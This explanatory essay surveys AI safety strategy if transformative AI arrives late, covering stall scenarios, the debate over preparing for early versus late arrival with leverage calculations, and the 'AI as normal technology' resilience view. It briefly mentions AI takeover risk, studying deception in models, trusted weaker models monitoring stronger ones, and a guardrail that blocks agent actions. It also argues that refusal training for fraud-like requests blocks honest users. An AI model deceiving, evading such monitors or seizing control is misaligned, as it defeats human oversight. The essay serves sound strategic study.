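# AI safety strategy if AI progress stalls or transformative AI is decades away

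## What a stall or a long wait would look like

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, either through misuse or because AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Much of the field's planning assumes that very powerful AI could arrive within a few years. But progress could stall, investors could pull out, or the technology could keep improving and still take decades to reach the level that worries people in the field. How they should prepare depends a good deal on which of these happens.

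Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety teams that test their models and train them to behave as intended. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, also work on safety. University groups do slower and often more theoretical research, and governments run bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The field is young, and is funded by donors, companies and taxpayers. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that ten years ago one colleague was still trying to found the field of AI governance, and says it now has hundreds of practitioners.

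### What would be late

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who defined it this way in 2016 while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He wanted a broader concept than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that nobody had explained how an advance in AI would produce change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

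Ord's version is easier to apply. He puts the threshold at roughly the point where AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (had goals that conflicted with ours), or has doubled the global rate of technological progress, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose that point because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be badly disrupted. AGI is a less useful marker because people already disagree about whether it is here. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that the best current systems qualify. Ord sets a higher bar for AGI but accepts that the question is debatable.

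A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to possible arrival dates for transformative AI. These probabilities are usually spread over a wide range of dates. Ord's 80% range, for example, runs from three years to a hundred. Here, early arrival means within about five years, and late arrival means after ten years or more.

The present paradigm, or dominant method, in AI is to train large neural networks first on enormous amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning. In the second step, as Wiblin describes it in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a model makes many attempts at a problem, software checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Scaling means improving AI by adding computing power, data and money while keeping broadly the same methods. A stall is a period of years in which the abilities of the best systems grow much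 more slowly than before. An AI winter is a long fall in funding for, and interest in, AI research, as happened in the mid-1970s and in the years after 1987.

### How "long" came to mean ten or twenty years

What people call a "long" wait for advanced AI has become shorter. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes the debate before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. People with short timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as ten or twenty years, and wanted to start preparing because preparation could take that long. People with long timelines replied that they saw no evidence of it coming in the next thirty years, so the work was premature. Toner cites a 2016 post that argued, over 8,500 words, for a better than 10 per cent chance of advanced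 AI by 2036.

By 2025, the heads of some AI companies were talking about timelines of two or three years, and many of the people who still had long timelines were saying ten or twenty. Ord's example of a forecaster with long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Toner's view has stayed much the same, but she no longer describes herself as having short timelines. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Helen Toner*, she said she counted as having short timelines when she entered the field because she thought very advanced AI was plausible within a couple of decades.

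The shift is clear among people who follow AI closely, though it may be confined to them. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* says would have struck most people as quite fast before ChatGPT. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, doubts that a cautious attitude to evidence still favours long timelines. A long wait therefore need not be a reason to leave the problem to the next generation, since ten to twenty years is about how long it takes to train a cohort of researchers and see them into senior posts.

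Late arrival could come about in at least four ways.

### Scaling stops paying off

AI progress could stall because more computing power and data yield smaller and smaller gains, or because further gains become too expensive for anyone to fund. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that the largest training run of 2020 cost $3 million to $5 million and that the cost rose about 300-fold over the next five years. Another rise of that size would bring the cost to $500 billion in 2030, more than he thinks technology companies could afford. If AI has not transformed the economy by then, he expects progress to taper off.

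AI progress had not tapered off by the middle of 2026. Wiblin points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, and says that the best models' score began to rise two to three times faster when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. He adds that other ways of analyzing the data show a smaller acceleration. On any of these analyses, repeated predictions of a stall had so far been wrong.

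If AI progress did stall, firms would still be working out what to do with existing systems, and engineers would keep making them cheaper. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of an ability, usually at high cost, and the point at which almost anyone can afford it. Even after the best models stopped improving, any help they can give a criminal or a hostile state would keep spreading for years, so work on misuse would remain urgent.

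The leading companies would probably lose their lead as rivals caught up. Some researchers would look for a new paradigm, and whoever found it might lead next. Public attention might shift from superhuman machines to AI's effects on fraud, schoolwork and jobs. Safety researchers would have time to finish studying a model before it became outdated. But if current methods could no longer produce progress, transformative AI would have to come from different ones, and nobody can say with much confidence how much of the research would still apply.

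### An investment bust starves development

Wiblin roughly estimates that the large technology companies are spending perhaps $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Because chips have a limited life, the data centres would need to bring in about $600 billion of revenue every year to earn investors a good return. In July he thought OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for more than $200 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. That would be a substantial part of the total, but revenue could still fall well short. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce* says companies increasingly finance the build-out with debt, which makes markets more fragile.

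A bust would reduce the training of new models much more than the running of existing ones. Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models to customers had passed 70 per cent by May 2026, according to figures Wiblin cites. A company in trouble would keep selling a product with that margin and cut its next big training run, which earns nothing until the model is ready to sell. Overextended companies would fail or sell themselves to stronger ones. Ord imagines a burst bubble removing the first movers, so that different firms lead the industry by 2035.

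This may be the harshest case for people working on safety. Safety teams at companies would face lay-offs, donors whose wealth is in AI shares would have less to give, and the public might well dismiss warnings about AI as part of the same craze that inflated the share prices.

None of this would show that the technology had failed. In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index weighted towards technology companies, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and many internet companies closed. But internet use kept growing during and after the crash, and later businesses used fibre-optic cable that bankrupt telecoms firms had laid.

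A crash could slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the spread of the internet. Internet adoption could keep growing on equipment that people had already built and paid for, but the abilities of the best AI models have grown through ever larger purchases of computing power. Chips also age faster than cable, although Wiblin says many still run at full capacity six to eight years after manufacture, and a glut of cheap ones might even help university researchers.

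AI progress could also stall without a crash. Sales could keep rising for years after models stopped improving, because most customers had barely started using them. Share prices and business results can move in opposite directions even over a few months. In the autumn of 2026, for example, shares fell in 37 of the 60 Nasdaq-100 companies whose earnings forecasts had risen, according to a Reuters analysis in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits* (2026).

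### Governments or companies slow it on purpose

This has some support inside the industry. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement that calls for an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for managing the speed of development. Voters can also slow development, though more crudely, by objecting to data centres.

In a deliberate slowdown, unlike in the other cases, people would still know how to build stronger systems but would choose not to. An election, a war scare or a rival caught cheating could reverse that choice, so nobody could count on a decade of slow progress. If chips and ideas had piled up in the meantime, progress might resume with a jump. Slowing one country can also strengthen another. Ord suggests that by 2035 American export controls on chips may have backfired, because they gave China both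 a motive to build its own chip industry and thirteen years to get good at it.

Existing systems would stay in use, presumably with more testing and licensing. The established companies might do rather well, because limits on frontier development would also protect the companies already at the frontier. Public attention would have to stay high, or the restrictions would lapse. Governments would need more safety specialists than ever to check that companies were keeping to the limits and to say what evidence would justify lifting them. If the field couldn't say what that evidence would be, the extra years would be largely wasted.

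### The last missing abilities take decades

In this scenario, models keep getting better every year, but some ability that transformative AI requires stays out of reach. Wiblin suggests it could be the ability to do messy work, meaning long tasks with vague goals and no automatic way to check the result. The best-known measure of progress, METR's time horizon, mostly leaves such work out. It is the length of task, measured by how many hours a human professional would need, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are fairly clearly specified problems in software, security and machine learning. Even so, METR's rule of thumb for tasks at the 50 per cent mark is that models always complete about a third of them, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. That is too unreliable for a company to replace its staff with models. Researchers have tried to measure the gap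 between performance on these tasks and on messy work by having AI manage simulated vending machines, and a real café and shop where it has to deal with employees, suppliers and government paperwork.

In an interview with Wiblin, Ord raised a different possibility, asking whether AI research mostly needs steady incremental improvements, which current models may be able to make, or rare creative ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce.

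Claims that AI agents need some missing ability before they can be useful deserve some suspicion. In October 2025, many in the industry thought agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would be of little use until someone solved continual learning (the ability to keep learning while at work) or found some other major improvement. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. As far as Wiblin could tell, this came from further scaling and reinforcement learning, without progress on any of the supposed obstacles.

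In this world, AI would be everywhere, and the companies selling it would be rich and politically powerful. In Ord's sketch of 2035, there could be double-digit unemployment, strong public feeling about AI, and a very different sense of what regulation is acceptable. Safety researchers would have jobs and a steady supply of real failures to study. But their most serious warning, that AI could take control from people, would look more overdue each year and compete for attention with many AI problems that were already happening.

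### Why one plan does not fit all four

The value of what the field does now would depend on the kind of stall. A cash reserve would help safety organisations survive a bust, but would matter much less if the industry stayed rich and progress towards AI's last few missing abilities was slow. Research fitted closely to today's models would stay useful through a deliberate pause, because work would resume on the same kind of model. It could lose most of its value if scaling failed and a new paradigm took over. Draft legislation might be welcomed during a slowdown that voters had asked for, but after a crash it would reach politicians who were trying to revive the industry.

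One case can also lead to another. Disappointing models would frighten investors, leaving developers unable to afford the next round of scaling. Political limits can also reduce investment. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI shares dropped in November 2026 after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres.

It also wouldn't be obvious at the time which case had begun, or whether any had. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how short timelines spread through the AI world early that year, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how forecasts lengthened again in the second half. By early 2026, many experts had returned to shorter timelines. 80,000 Hours observes that AI kept getting a bit more useful every month throughout this period. A planner who relied on the public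 mood to detect a stall would have declared one in the autumn of 2025, when the public saw GPT-5 as a flop, though by Wiblin's account it was exactly on the existing trend.

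## Two views: prepare for early arrival first, or spread the effort

People who accept that transformative AI could be decades away still disagree about how much work to do on that possibility now. Some would put most of the field's effort into preparing for early arrival, even if they consider late arrival more likely. Others would spread the effort more evenly. They disagree mostly about leverage, which is how much a given amount of work changes the outcome in each scenario. A researcher can reasonably focus on an unlikely scenario if her work would matter much more there.

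This debate predates the current AI boom. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argued that some kinds of work gain from an early start and others from waiting. On the Global Priorities Project's site, Ord recommended more work over the following decade on setting the field's course, improving its abilities and making it grow. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) used formal models to argue that, other things being equal, people should prioritize risks that might come early, because nobody knows when the risks will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will join later. Cotton-Barratt thought early AI relatively unlikely, but he suspected that people were giving it too little attention, given that they would have no later chance to deal with it.

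### The case for putting early arrival first

Each person's safety work counts for more if transformative AI arrives early, because fewer other people will be contributing. If it arrives in 2028, most of the people who could help make it safe already work on the problem or at least know about it. By 2045, governments will have had two decades to take an interest, and people now at school will be running research groups. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, takes this argument from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, along with a second one about how well people can target their work.

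If transformative AI arrives soon, it will probably come from well-known companies, using methods that researchers can study today. A team testing a monitoring system on a current model would then be working with something similar to the AI that will matter. Researchers preparing for AI in 2045 have to guess who will build it, how it will work and which country it will be in. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that the balance of power between countries is also harder to predict further ahead.

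Early arrival may also be more dangerous. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), expect AI to improve faster around the critical moment if that moment comes soon. The defences they find most promising use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones and help train them, and work less well when abilities jump. However, today's models learn first from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to teach them human values, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage. MacAskill and Taylor still think the overall risk is probably lower if transformative AI comes later.

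Delaney argues that if someone thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, most of the risk they do see probably comes from transformative AI arriving unusually early. Half of that risk might fall in the earliest fifth of their timelines, so they should focus on those scenarios if their main aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

But work does not always have more leverage in a riskier world. Suppose a given amount of work always changes the odds of disaster by the same factor. The change in probability is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of disaster, so it is largest when p is about 50 per cent and very small when p is near 0 or 100 per cent. If the risk were 20 per cent under early arrival and 5 per cent under late arrival, work on early arrival would have just over three times the leverage. If the risks were 95 and 50 per cent, work on late arrival would have about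 five times the leverage. Delaney notes that very pessimistic people may prefer late arrival for roughly this reason: if anyone survives, it will probably be because there was more time. The argument from risk is therefore most persuasive to people who are only moderately worried.

The last argument for preparing for early arrival first is that it is easier to recover if the forecast is wrong. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2031, the field will still have time to make longer plans and carry them out. If it arrives in 2029, people who spent the preceding years on a plan for the 2040s cannot get those years back.

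### What Ord would add

In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord agrees that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the time when society will be least ready. He also thinks governments give early arrival far too little weight. But he rejects the blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two.

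He compares this to a town beside a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan because it could not build defences within a year. But if it only plans an evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have spent building earthworks to divert the lava.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which Ord published in March 2026, gives two main reasons for work on late arrival. One is that the world will have changed by the time AI arrives. By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, had not been published nine years before Ord was writing, and the next nine years could bring as large a change. By then China may also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source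 of chips. Ord therefore puts less value on plans that depend on who currently runs the leading companies and governments, and he is less willing to compromise his values to please them. He is also more open to ideas that have no chance at present. He told Wiblin that a European or international AI project would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to work on if it were ten years away.

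Ord's other reason is that some of the most valuable work takes years to pay off, such as earning a doctorate or rising to a senior post in government. Building a new research field takes even longer. Such work can also compound, because the first people bring in others. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord reckons that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

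This example makes long projects look better than they are on average, because most new organisations do not grow for 17 years. A founder deciding today should use the average for all new organisations, including those that closed, and then allow for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

Ord thinks people make that last allowance too large. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting from planning it to a year or more after publication. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would keep about 80 per cent of its expected value. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but he now considers that argument weaker. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses it would remain their best about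 half the time after allowing for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

He suspects that fear of regret distorts these decisions. People can easily imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but that does not make the project a bad bet.

### Probability, leverage and finishing in time

Both views fit the same formula. The value of a project is a sum over all the dates on which transformative AI might arrive:

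value = Σ (probability of the date × leverage at that date × share of the project finished by then)

Ord's 80 per cent follows if leverage is the same at every date and the project is worth nothing until its fifth year. If work instead has L times as much leverage when AI arrives within five years, the project loses 0.2L/(0.2L + 0.8) of its value by missing the early case. The loss is 20 per cent when L is 1, a third when L is 2, half when L is 4 and 71 per cent when L is 10.

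So a five-year project has to be at least 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative if leverage is equal, twice as good at L = 4, and 3.5 times as good at L = 10. In the interview, Ord allows for a loss of "20% or even 50%" but replies that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact easily makes up for it. He is right about such projects, even if early work has ten times the leverage, but few people have an option that good. If someone's long project is just twice as good as the quick one, it is the better choice only when L is below four.

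Nobody has measured L, but *Timelines to what?* tries to estimate it. It starts from Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will fall, weighted by importance: 15 per cent before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent later. To allow for leverage, it multiplies the first share by three, divides the last by three and rescales the total to 100 per cent. The share before 2029 rises from 15 to 44 per cent, and the share after 2036 falls from 40 to 13 per cent. The post adapts its multipliers from Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey, which asked a slightly different question, and says they may be "totally wrong".

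The post applies these weights to a choice many people in their twenties face: whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. It assumes that the degree would make someone 40 per cent more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the leverage multipliers, the student gives up 15 points of importance and gains 18 (40 per cent of the 45 points that fall in those eight years), so the degree is worth taking. With them, the student gives up 44 points and gains about 17, so it is not. The degree stops being worth taking once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, so a multiplier of three could be much too high without changing the advice.

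MacAskill and Taylor doubt that the same multiplier works for everyone. They calculate the value of preventing an AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. They estimated that a future without a takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if AI fully automated AI research in 2035 rather than 2027, and 55 to 90 per cent more valuable if this happened in 2035 rather than 2045. They worried more about a handful of people seizing power in the 2027 case, and about China and other authoritarian states controlling more of the future in the 2045 case.

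These results come from multiplying guesses together. The two researchers' figures for the value of the future differ by a factor of three to five, and they admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured 2027. Their main point doesn't depend on the exact figures, because anyone comparing dates has to consider what success would be worth as well as how likely it is. By their figures, a researcher should focus on AI arriving in 2027 if she can reduce the risk in that case by about one and a half times as much as if it arrives in 2035.

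MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition, but donors probably do not. If AI arrives in 2027, there will be too few people to hire and too little time to start new organisations, so tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. By 2035, a donor might be able to pay for research by large numbers of AI systems that humans could trust or at least control. For people working on how power and values should survive the arrival of advanced AI, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for dates such as 2045, because a takeover is less likely to make that work pointless if AI arrives later.

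### How much to put on each

An individual can choose one kind of work, but the field as a whole has to divide its effort. Take a fixed budget and give a share x to early arrival and the rest to late arrival. For simplicity, count everything beyond five years as late, so that early arrival has a probability of 0.2 and late arrival 0.8. Assume that returns diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of the work on one case adds the same benefit. If early work has L times the leverage, the total benefit is

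0.2L × ln(x) + 0.8 × ln(1 − x)

The best division is the one where moving a little effort either way makes no difference. At that point 0.2L/x equals 0.8/(1 − x), which gives

x = 0.2L/(0.2L + 0.8)

This is the same expression as the one for the loss on a five-year project, because both depend on how much of the total weight falls on early arrival. The table gives the best share for early-arrival work at this probability and two others.

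| Chance of early arrival | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

With a 20 per cent chance of early arrival, preparing for it should get more than half the effort only if that work has more than four times the leverage of work for later arrival (L > 4). Someone who gives early arrival even odds would put two thirds of the effort there at L = 2. People who agree about leverage can therefore want very different budgets if they disagree about the odds.

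The best split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If benefits grow with the square root of effort, returns diminish more slowly, and the best early share is 20 per cent at L = 2, still half at L = 4, and 86 per cent at L = 10. If returns did not diminish at all, the whole budget should go to whichever case had more weight, so late arrival would get nothing if L were even slightly above four. Spreading the effort makes sense because returns usually do diminish, with the hundredth person on a problem adding less than the tenth.

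The model leaves out work that helps in both cases. If a quarter of the work on early arrival were just as useful when AI came late, the best early share at L = 4 would rise from half to two thirds. If half the work carried over, the whole budget should go to early arrival, because that would also produce enough work that is useful if AI comes late. One reason to expect some carry-over, given by MacAskill and Taylor, is that research aimed at early arrival builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

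Work aimed at late arrival can also help if transformative AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests starting long-term research now so that AI agents can take it over and finish it within a couple of years. If that worked, a project planned for fifteen years might produce results in five, and Ord's distinction between quick and slow research would matter less. This approach would not speed up a treaty or a civil service career, because the delay there comes from other people.

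### Whether the field can switch later

The model also treats the division of effort as permanent, although the field could choose again in 2031. Suppose that, if AI has not arrived after the first five years, the field spends the next ten preparing only for late arrival, at the same level of effort. If work done then is as good as work done now, the best early share for the first five years is 60 per cent even when leverage is equal, and 100 per cent once early work has twice the leverage. On that assumption, the case for preparing for early arrival first does not depend on a tenfold advantage.

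The weak point of preparing for early arrival first is the assumption that late-arrival work can wait. Some of that work needs serial time, meaning calendar time that extra people or money cannot shorten. Delaney thinks on balance that the arguments for early arrival are a bit stronger, but he makes an exception for this kind of work and gives building a community as his example.

Delaying the recruitment of doctoral students leaves them fewer years to work before transformative AI arrives. Students who start a five-year doctorate in 2026 finish in 2031, but if the field waits until 2031 to recruit them, they finish in 2036. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, the delay reduces their working years after the doctorate from fourteen to nine. If it arrives in 2036, the delay reduces them from five to none. Preparing for early arrival first and recruiting students later is therefore most harmful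 if transformative AI takes about ten years, and more tolerable if it takes thirty.

Growth adds to the loss from putting early arrival first. MacAskill and Taylor say that the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of AI safety's staff and donors, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Starting five years late leaves a field that grows at 10 per cent a year about 38 per cent smaller at every later date, and one that grows at 25 per cent about two-thirds smaller. These figures overstate the loss, since urgent work attracts recruits too. A field may also grow faster after a late start if the problem has become obvious by then.

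Some ideas also take years of thought. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to remove nuclear-capable bombers in a way the other side could check. As Ord tells it in the interview, someone eventually proposed sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for spy planes to see. He doubts anyone would have thought of this in the first week, and says governments first had to accept destroying weapons they had already paid for. He thinks many people who now say nobody could verify an AI treaty have spent less than a day on the question.

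Another difficulty with switching is that nothing forces anyone to do it. Suppose the chance of transformative AI within the next five years is one in five today, and is still one in five in 2031, 2036 and so on. A planner who puts early arrival first would have the same reason to do so each time. The chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived after twenty years would be about 41 per cent, and by then the field could have spent two decades on five-year plans. Planners who promise to switch later need to set a date, or at least describe the evidence that would lead them to switch.

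Other work can wait without much loss. Researchers cannot usefully test ways to monitor a kind of AI that nobody has built, and a detailed bill drafted now for the politics of 2040 would be out of date by then. The work that suffers most from delay often needs few resources to start. A few doctoral places or a small group studying treaty verification would take little away from preparing for early arrival, and they could expand if transformative AI took longer to arrive.

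### Being ready at any time

A single research programme can also prepare for both cases. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this "anytime preparedness" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They recommend running projects with different levels of ambition side by side, so that the programme can offer its best results so far whenever dangerous AI arrives. In computer science, an "anytime" algorithm similarly gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped, and a better one the longer it runs.

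Their own plan is to build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals of its own. In the short term, they would further train an existing advanced model to generate possible explanations and estimate how badly a user's request could turn out. This model would serve as a guardrail that could block an AI agent's proposed action if the chance of harm was too high. In the longer term, they want to train a new kind of system from scratch using Bayesian methods, which track how probable each explanation is given the evidence. They expect this system to be much safer because it would not start by imitating humans or learn by pursuing rewards.

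The guardrail would be useful if AI arrived early, though Bengio and colleagues expect it to provide weaker assurances. What researchers learned about estimating harm could also help with the longer project. But the new system would need a different training method, and the programme would have to decide how many people should develop it and how many should improve a guardrail that already worked. A company or donor under pressure could ask for a better guardrail every year and never leave enough staff for the system meant to replace it.

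*Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives a broader reason to prepare for several arrival dates at once. The same risk can arise in different ways at different times. Very large effects from climate change within a decade, for example, would likely come from an unforeseen feedback, whereas later damage could come from the steady build-up of emissions. Work on one would not necessarily help with the other. The risks from early and late AI may differ in the same way, which would limit how much any single project can help with both.

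### Who works on what now

Ord wants the field to prepare for every plausible arrival period while individuals specialise, and Delaney agrees. People who already work at a leading AI company or in an important government post are well placed to help if transformative AI arrives soon. A school pupil who gives early arrival the same odds as they do should still plan for a later one, because she is not yet in a good position to help. MacAskill and Taylor make a similar distinction between projects. Outreach to school pupils, support for politicians starting out in state office and help for AI safety researchers in China are all much more valuable if AI arrives later. Detailed plans for using today's safety methods are most valuable if it arrives soon.

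It is much harder to say whether the field already does enough to prepare for late arrival. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord writes that people who work on AI's risks already hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He sees far more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. But he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing. Public appeals are also a poor guide to how much work is being done, since a university group can spend ten years on theory without publishing an appeal for it.

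*Timelines to what?* puts about 44 per cent of the weight on the years before 2029 and suggests that the field's actual division of effort may not be very far from that. This too is an impression, because nobody appears to have published a count of how much effort goes to each timeline, though Delaney suggests that somebody should do one. The count would be hard to make, because a team studying deception in current models might help whether transformative AI arrives early or late, and grant records seldom show when a project is expected to be useful.

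Even a rough count of how effort is now split would change the advice to newcomers. Suppose half the effort should go to preparing for early arrival. If 80 per cent already does, the next recruit should work on late arrival, even if early work has four times the leverage. If only 30 per cent does, the next recruit should work on early arrival.

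## The view that slow change is the normal case

Planning for early or late arrival assumes that transformative AI will arrive at an identifiable time, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change the economy about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They argue that most of the effects would take decades even if models kept improving quickly.

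The word "normal" has caused some confusion. Narayanan roughly foresees AI to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions, and *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects that the word hardly fits such AI. But he and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal. They mean that people will adopt AI as they adopted earlier technologies and can stay in control of it. When GPT-5 disappointed the public, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who came to share their view because of the release might have misunderstood the view. It is mainly about how society absorbs AI, so one weak model is little evidence for it.

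### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four processes that people often conflate, each with its own limit on speed. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, which can require new laws and new ways of running a company.

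Inventing new AI methods depends on affordable hardware and on researchers' willingness to try unfashionable ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that it is now neglecting alternatives to the transformer. But their case for slow change relies least on limits to invention, and they accept that methods could improve suddenly.

Innovation is slow where products have to learn from the real world and mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but it took more than two decades because developers could not put unsafe cars on the road to collect that data.

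Hospitals show why adoption can be slow. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

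Diffusion takes longest. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, and they then had to hire and train workers differently.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal from the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both the speed limits and the slow diffusion. *AI is not normal technology* objects more narrowly that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. Managers took decades to reorganise factories around electric motors, but an AI that learned as well as a person might do much of that kind of reorganising itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody could build such an AI in a laboratory because it would have to learn from long experience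 in real workplaces, and much of the dispute depends on whether they are right.

### Resilience in place of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, so they look for policies that would still help if their own forecast were wrong. Their approach, which they call resilience, is to prepare society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source.

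Fraudulent email illustrates the reasoning. A request for a persuasive message looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so training a model to refuse would block honest users and miss careful criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work at the receiving end, whoever or whatever wrote the message.

The alternative is nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) to limit who can obtain powerful AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with controlling nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, a material that is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that public models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Governments would therefore have to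 keep tightening the rules, perhaps until they controlled what researchers could publish. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also let a flaw in one model expose everyone who used it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

For computer security, they want AI-assisted testing of the systems that schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses run, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws in them. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts use AI to try to make dangerous compounds. The 2025 essay adds early warning systems, compulsory accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical experts in government. It also recommends support for a free press and fair labour markets, on the grounds that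 AI is only one of the shocks a democracy has to survive.

They describe all of these as "no regret" policies. Open-weight releases, more competition between developers, and having several regulators instead of one would help only if their view of AI is right. They admit that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they would still pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

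In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) considers whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan say he accepts their economics but thinks AI's unexpected abilities may require governments to keep some products off the market. In reply, they concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change their habits. Slow diffusion therefore gives no protection against misuse. Protection depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition for the hospitals and power grids that are poorly defended today.

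Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the United States is bad at this kind of work. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. This is a serious weakness, because a plan that depends on competent government may not be carried out. A temporary restriction could give a hospital time to repair its systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan allow that such limits might help in the short run. The case against restriction also does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, as noted on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

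### Doubts within effective altruism

Some members of the effective altruism movement hold a similar view about timing for different reasons. They think AGI by 2030 is very unlikely, and they want the movement to re-examine its belief in short timelines before a crash in AI shares forces it to.

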